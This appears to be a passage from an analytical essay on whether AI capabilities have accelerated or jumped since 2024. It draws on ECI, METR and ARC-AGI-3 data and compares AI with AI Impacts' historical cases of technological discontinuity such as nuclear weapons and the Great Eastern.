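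A second measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI finds that growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which uses METR's revised set of tasks from January 2026, reports a bigger change, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold a year. That is nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

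The timing is evidence against increased spending as the direct cause. The cloud companies' capital spending was flat in 2023, and chips take about half a year to arrive, so most of the equipment running in April 2024 was bought before their budgets grew. However, the companies were already shifting those budgets towards AI chips, and a break that a statistical model dates to April could have come some months later.

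The kind of model that improved is stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to the data and checks how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of its four measures show strong signs of acceleration since 2023. For those three, the best fit is two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models start with a one-off gain and then improve two to three times as fast as other models.

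Progress in models without reasoning slowed to 6 ECI points a year, while reasoning models gained 14. If extra money had driven the acceleration, both kinds should have sped up, since their developers had the same growing budgets. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because after 2024 developers put their best people and data into reasoning models and neglected the others.

Money still mattered, because researchers needed compute for the experiments that made reasoning work. But the first rounds of reasoning training were cheap enough that a developer who knew the method could have paid for them with a 2022 budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute and developers can no longer scale it up cheaply.

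### Whether any release stood a year above trend

OpenAI's o1 is the best candidate for a jump since the surge began. It scored 6 points more than o1-mini, which came out three months earlier. The old pace of 8 points a year would have added 2 points in that time, so the other 4 equal about half a year of progress. o1 also scored about 3 points above the old trend extended from GPT-4, or a third of a year of progress.

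GPT-6 Astra was even closer to the newer trend. A line rising 14 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro would have reached 165 by September 2026, and Astra scored 167. The difference is less than two months of progress at that rate.

GPT-4's score may have arrived about 11 months early, since no model beat it for 11 months. This assumes that the frontier would otherwise have kept rising steadily. The estimate is loose because there are few reliable scores from before 2023 to establish the earlier trend. GPT-4 also came out before the surge in capital spending, so that spending did not cause the largest lead in the series.

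Public scores may miss an acceleration inside the companies. According to Globaia, a website that collects AI indicators, METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company's progress had about doubled, based partly on unreleased models. METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, the acceleration would show up on the ECI only once Anthropic released those models, and the cause would probably be AI doing more of the research.

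### Why a single benchmark can leap while the index does not

Some tests have shown very large gains over the same months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

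A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this. Test designers often assume that the chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

An improvement in ability barely changes a test score when ability is far below the test's difficulty, but the same improvement changes it a great deal when the two are close. The formula can also convert a score into the gap between ability and difficulty.

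| Date (2026) | Best score | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | 62.7% | +0.5 |

On this scale, models gained about 4.5 units in the four months to July and 1.4 units in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they are as consistent with steady progress as with a leap.

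New benchmarks tend to produce such curves because their designers choose problems that current models cannot solve, since a test that every model passes would not distinguish between them. Scores therefore start near zero and climb quickly once models can solve some of the problems. The ECI moves less because it combines nearly 40 benchmarks of different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. While scores on one benchmark are rising quickly, scores on others are already near their maximum or still near zero.

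The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Using the second score would add 37 points to the leap without any change in the model.

Some critics doubt that any of these scales can measure a jump. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model sets the size of the intervals, so the difference in ability between 85 and 100 need not equal the difference between 115 and 130. It also argues that people design benchmarks in response to existing models, which could affect results such as the 2024 acceleration. The objection applies equally to a finding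 that no jump occurred. An index can rise 14 points a year while a particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks, changes suddenly, and that skill might matter more than the average.

### AI Impacts' study of 38 trends

The AI data cover one surge and a few years. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts looked for jumps in the longer history of technology. AI Impacts picked inventions that people describe as sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, chose a measure for each, and collected past records.

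For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was equal to, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump was 95 years. They called a jump *robust* if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record stood well outside any plausible continuation of it.

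Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a century. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of more than a century, and ten events caused all of those jumps. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat these shares as a rough upper limit for technology in general. They also expect many small errors in the data.

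How often a trend jumped depended on what it measured.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Brightest artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | Cotton ginned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as price or effects on society | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 |

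AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for this pattern. People search hard for ways to improve the measures they care about most and usually find many small ones, so those measures rise smoothly. Few people care about a ship's size for its own sake, so ships can stay much smaller than is technically possible until somebody decides to build a very large one.

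In these terms, training compute is a feature of an AI model, while its usefulness to customers measures how well it does its job. The history suggests that a late rush of money is more likely to produce a jump in training compute than in usefulness. But only six trends measured how well a product did its job, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

The study found no jump of more than ten years in two older cases from AI. One was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, though the study had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. The other was chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

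### Nuclear weapons: a crash programme and new physics

Nuclear weapons combined the largest robust jump of modern times with one of the largest sudden investments. Between about the year 800 and 1942, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to nearly twice as powerful, an improvement of about 0.11% a year. Fat Man, a bomb the United States dropped in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts that jump at nearly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

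The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and coincided with a jump in explosive power. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argues that physics would have produced the jump on any budget. Nuclear reactions release about 100,000 times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical reactions, and no fuel has an energy density in between. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material, the *critical mass*, before a chain reaction can start. If governments had spent a little on the problem every year for centuries, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones.

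Gwern objected to the argument about critical mass, noting that engineers can build very weak nuclear weapons and that a badly made bomb can fizzle. The American Davy Crockett, for example, had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. One reply was that such weapons may be weak in total yet still far more powerful than TNT for their weight. The gap between nuclear and chemical energy is therefore the stronger half of Grace's explanation.

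According to Grace, spending less on the Manhattan Project would have delayed the first atomic bomb but left it about as powerful. About half of the project's cost came from enriching uranium by several methods at once, because nobody knew which would work and the United States was at war. Other countries later built bombs for much less.

Physicists mostly came to think an atomic bomb was possible from about 1939, and the United States began spending heavily on one within a few years. AI Impacts notes that nobody had considered the investment earlier and turned it down. The delay came from a lack of knowledge, not from reluctance to spend. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it discovered an entirely new method and had a reserve of chips ready for it. The comparison doesn't fit a developer whose investors had merely doubted a method that was already working, because weaker versions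 of its system would already exist.

The jump disappears when explosive power is compared by cost. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and that each extra Fat Man bomb cost about $16,800 for every ton of TNT it could replace. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the second figure to $111,000. The TNT price leaves out the casing, which favors conventional bombs, but these comparisons give no sign that nuclear explosive power was suddenly cheap.

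The cost of destroying a city fell faster. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs, including the cost of the project, were about as expensive as firebombing for the same number of deaths. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 nuclear weapons, they were about ten times cheaper. Even this drop took five years, though a general would still have seen a jump in 1945, because one aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds.

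### The *Great Eastern*: one builder's giant ship

The steamship *Great Eastern* is the study's closest match to a single buyer making one enormous investment. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted a ship that could sail from London to Australia without refueling. According to EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern*, he persuaded the Eastern Steam Navigation Company to let him take the idea of a large ship to its limits. The ship was launched in 1858 and was 692 feet long.

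AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Their carrying capacity, as shipbuilders then measured it, grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, about six times the 1855 figure. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 420 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* subtracts the three years since the last record and puts the jump at 416 years.

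The *Great Eastern* is a clear jump only if the earlier trend in ship size was exponential. But the growth rate of warships had been rising, and a hyperbola fits their sizes better. That curve rises towards infinity at about 1869, so it makes the *Great Eastern* only 11 years early, the most that any ship built then could have been. The hyperbola was a poor forecast too, since ships did not become infinitely large by 1869, and the true size of the jump is probably between the estimates from the two trends.

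The unit of measurement makes as much difference. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent analysis by Nuño Sempere, uses length and finds a jump of about 40 years, with the ship not quite twice as long as its predecessors. The ship can therefore count as 11, 40 or 416 years ahead of its time.

The jump came from iron hulls as well as Brunel's willingness to build so large. Shipbuilders had recently learned to make hulls of iron, and wooden ships were close to the size at which they broke under their own weight. The Royal Navy's first iron-hulled warship, HMS *Warrior*, followed in 1860 and was also a 77-year jump in tonnage. In the terms of the AI debate, iron had created slack, and Brunel used nearly all of it in one step, while the Navy used it more gradually.

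The venture failed as a business. Its first voyage to America earned $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected, and the ship lost money for years until its owners sold it. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899. When one buyer outspends everyone else and the purchase loses money, the record can stand for decades because nobody has a reason to copy it.

### When spending alone has produced a jump

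*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large, robust jumps. Money or determination seems to be the main cause of only a few. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired its shells 25 miles high, far above any earlier gun. Grace suggests that engineers could have built it sooner, but that nobody had wanted such an inaccurate and costly gun until Germany hoped to frighten the people of Paris. The first great Egyptian pyramids may be another case. Their builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in a few steps, and nobody built higher for almost four thousand years.

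In each of these cases, and in the *Great Eastern*'s, the measure was size or height, the method was already known or nearly known, and the result had limited practical use. Progress then stalled. A single hundredfold training run might follow the same pattern if customers did not want the resulting model.

Several other jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aircraft improved in speed and range every year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first two pilots to do so, in 1919, were about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles had to travel at several thousand miles an hour to reach another continent, so the first one to do so was certain to be faster than every aircraft. More spending could bring the date of reaching a threshold forward by a few years, but it did little to change the size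 of the jump.

The transatlantic telegraph is a case of late funding that ended in a jump. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. The second, laid by the *Great Eastern*, came eight years later. Grace reports that the delay was mostly due to a lack of support, although people had celebrated the first cable in the streets. The new cable cut the time to send a short message across the Atlantic from more than a week to almost nothing. The jump happened because a cable that reaches only halfway is useless, so investors could not fund a series of slightly better ones.

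Unlike the cable company, AI developers can sell a model of almost any size. Training compute has also grown far faster than ships did. A sixfold step in ship size equalled four centuries of growth, because ships had been growing by less than half a per cent a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a sixfold step equals about 13 months of growth. To equal ten years of growth, a developer would need a run about 10 million times larger than the last one. All the AI chips running in March 2026, used together for four months, could support a run about 250 times the size of Grok 4's, which equals at most 3.4 years of growth. So by AI Impacts' ten-year standard, no purchase of existing chips could cause a jump in training compute. For capabilities to jump, they would have to rise much faster with compute than they have so far.

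### How far the history applies to AI

In the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, several other people disputed how to read such cases. One objection was that a clever choice of measure and period can make almost any break in history disappear, as cost per ton of TNT does for nuclear weapons. The opposite objection was that dramatic inventions often turn out to be gradual on the measure that mattered. The MOSFET, the type of transistor that most chips now use, was at first slower and less reliable than its rivals, and calculations per dollar rose at much the same rate before and after its invention in 1959.

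One contributor compared nuclear weapons with steam engines. The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate in advance how much energy a bomb would release, so it made sense to spend a huge sum on one design. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error from 1698, when Thomas Savery built the first commercial one, until 1824, when Sadi Carnot published the theory of how efficient an engine could be. AI seems closer to steam engines, because developers can predict roughly how a larger model will score on some tests but not which new things it will be able to do. They therefore have reason to proceed in steps.

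Researchers also disagree about how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* judged the histories of 50 technologies, without starting from trends that already looked sudden, and found a plausible big jump in 12 of them (24%). If only a third of those survived a stricter check, as the source supposes for the sake of argument, the rate would be 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. The difference probably comes from how each project picked its cases, which is also a matter of judgement.

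These rates cover the whole history of a technology, but a late rush of investment would have to cause a jump within a few years. In AI Impacts' data, trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. AI companies set records far more often than shipbuilders did, so a rate per record may suit them better. About 1.4% of new records in the study were large, robust jumps. The lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and at 1.4% per change there was a 79% chance of seeing no such jump. The smooth record since the surge began would therefore be likely even if AI were as prone to jumps as the technologies in the study, which AI Impacts chose for being sudden.
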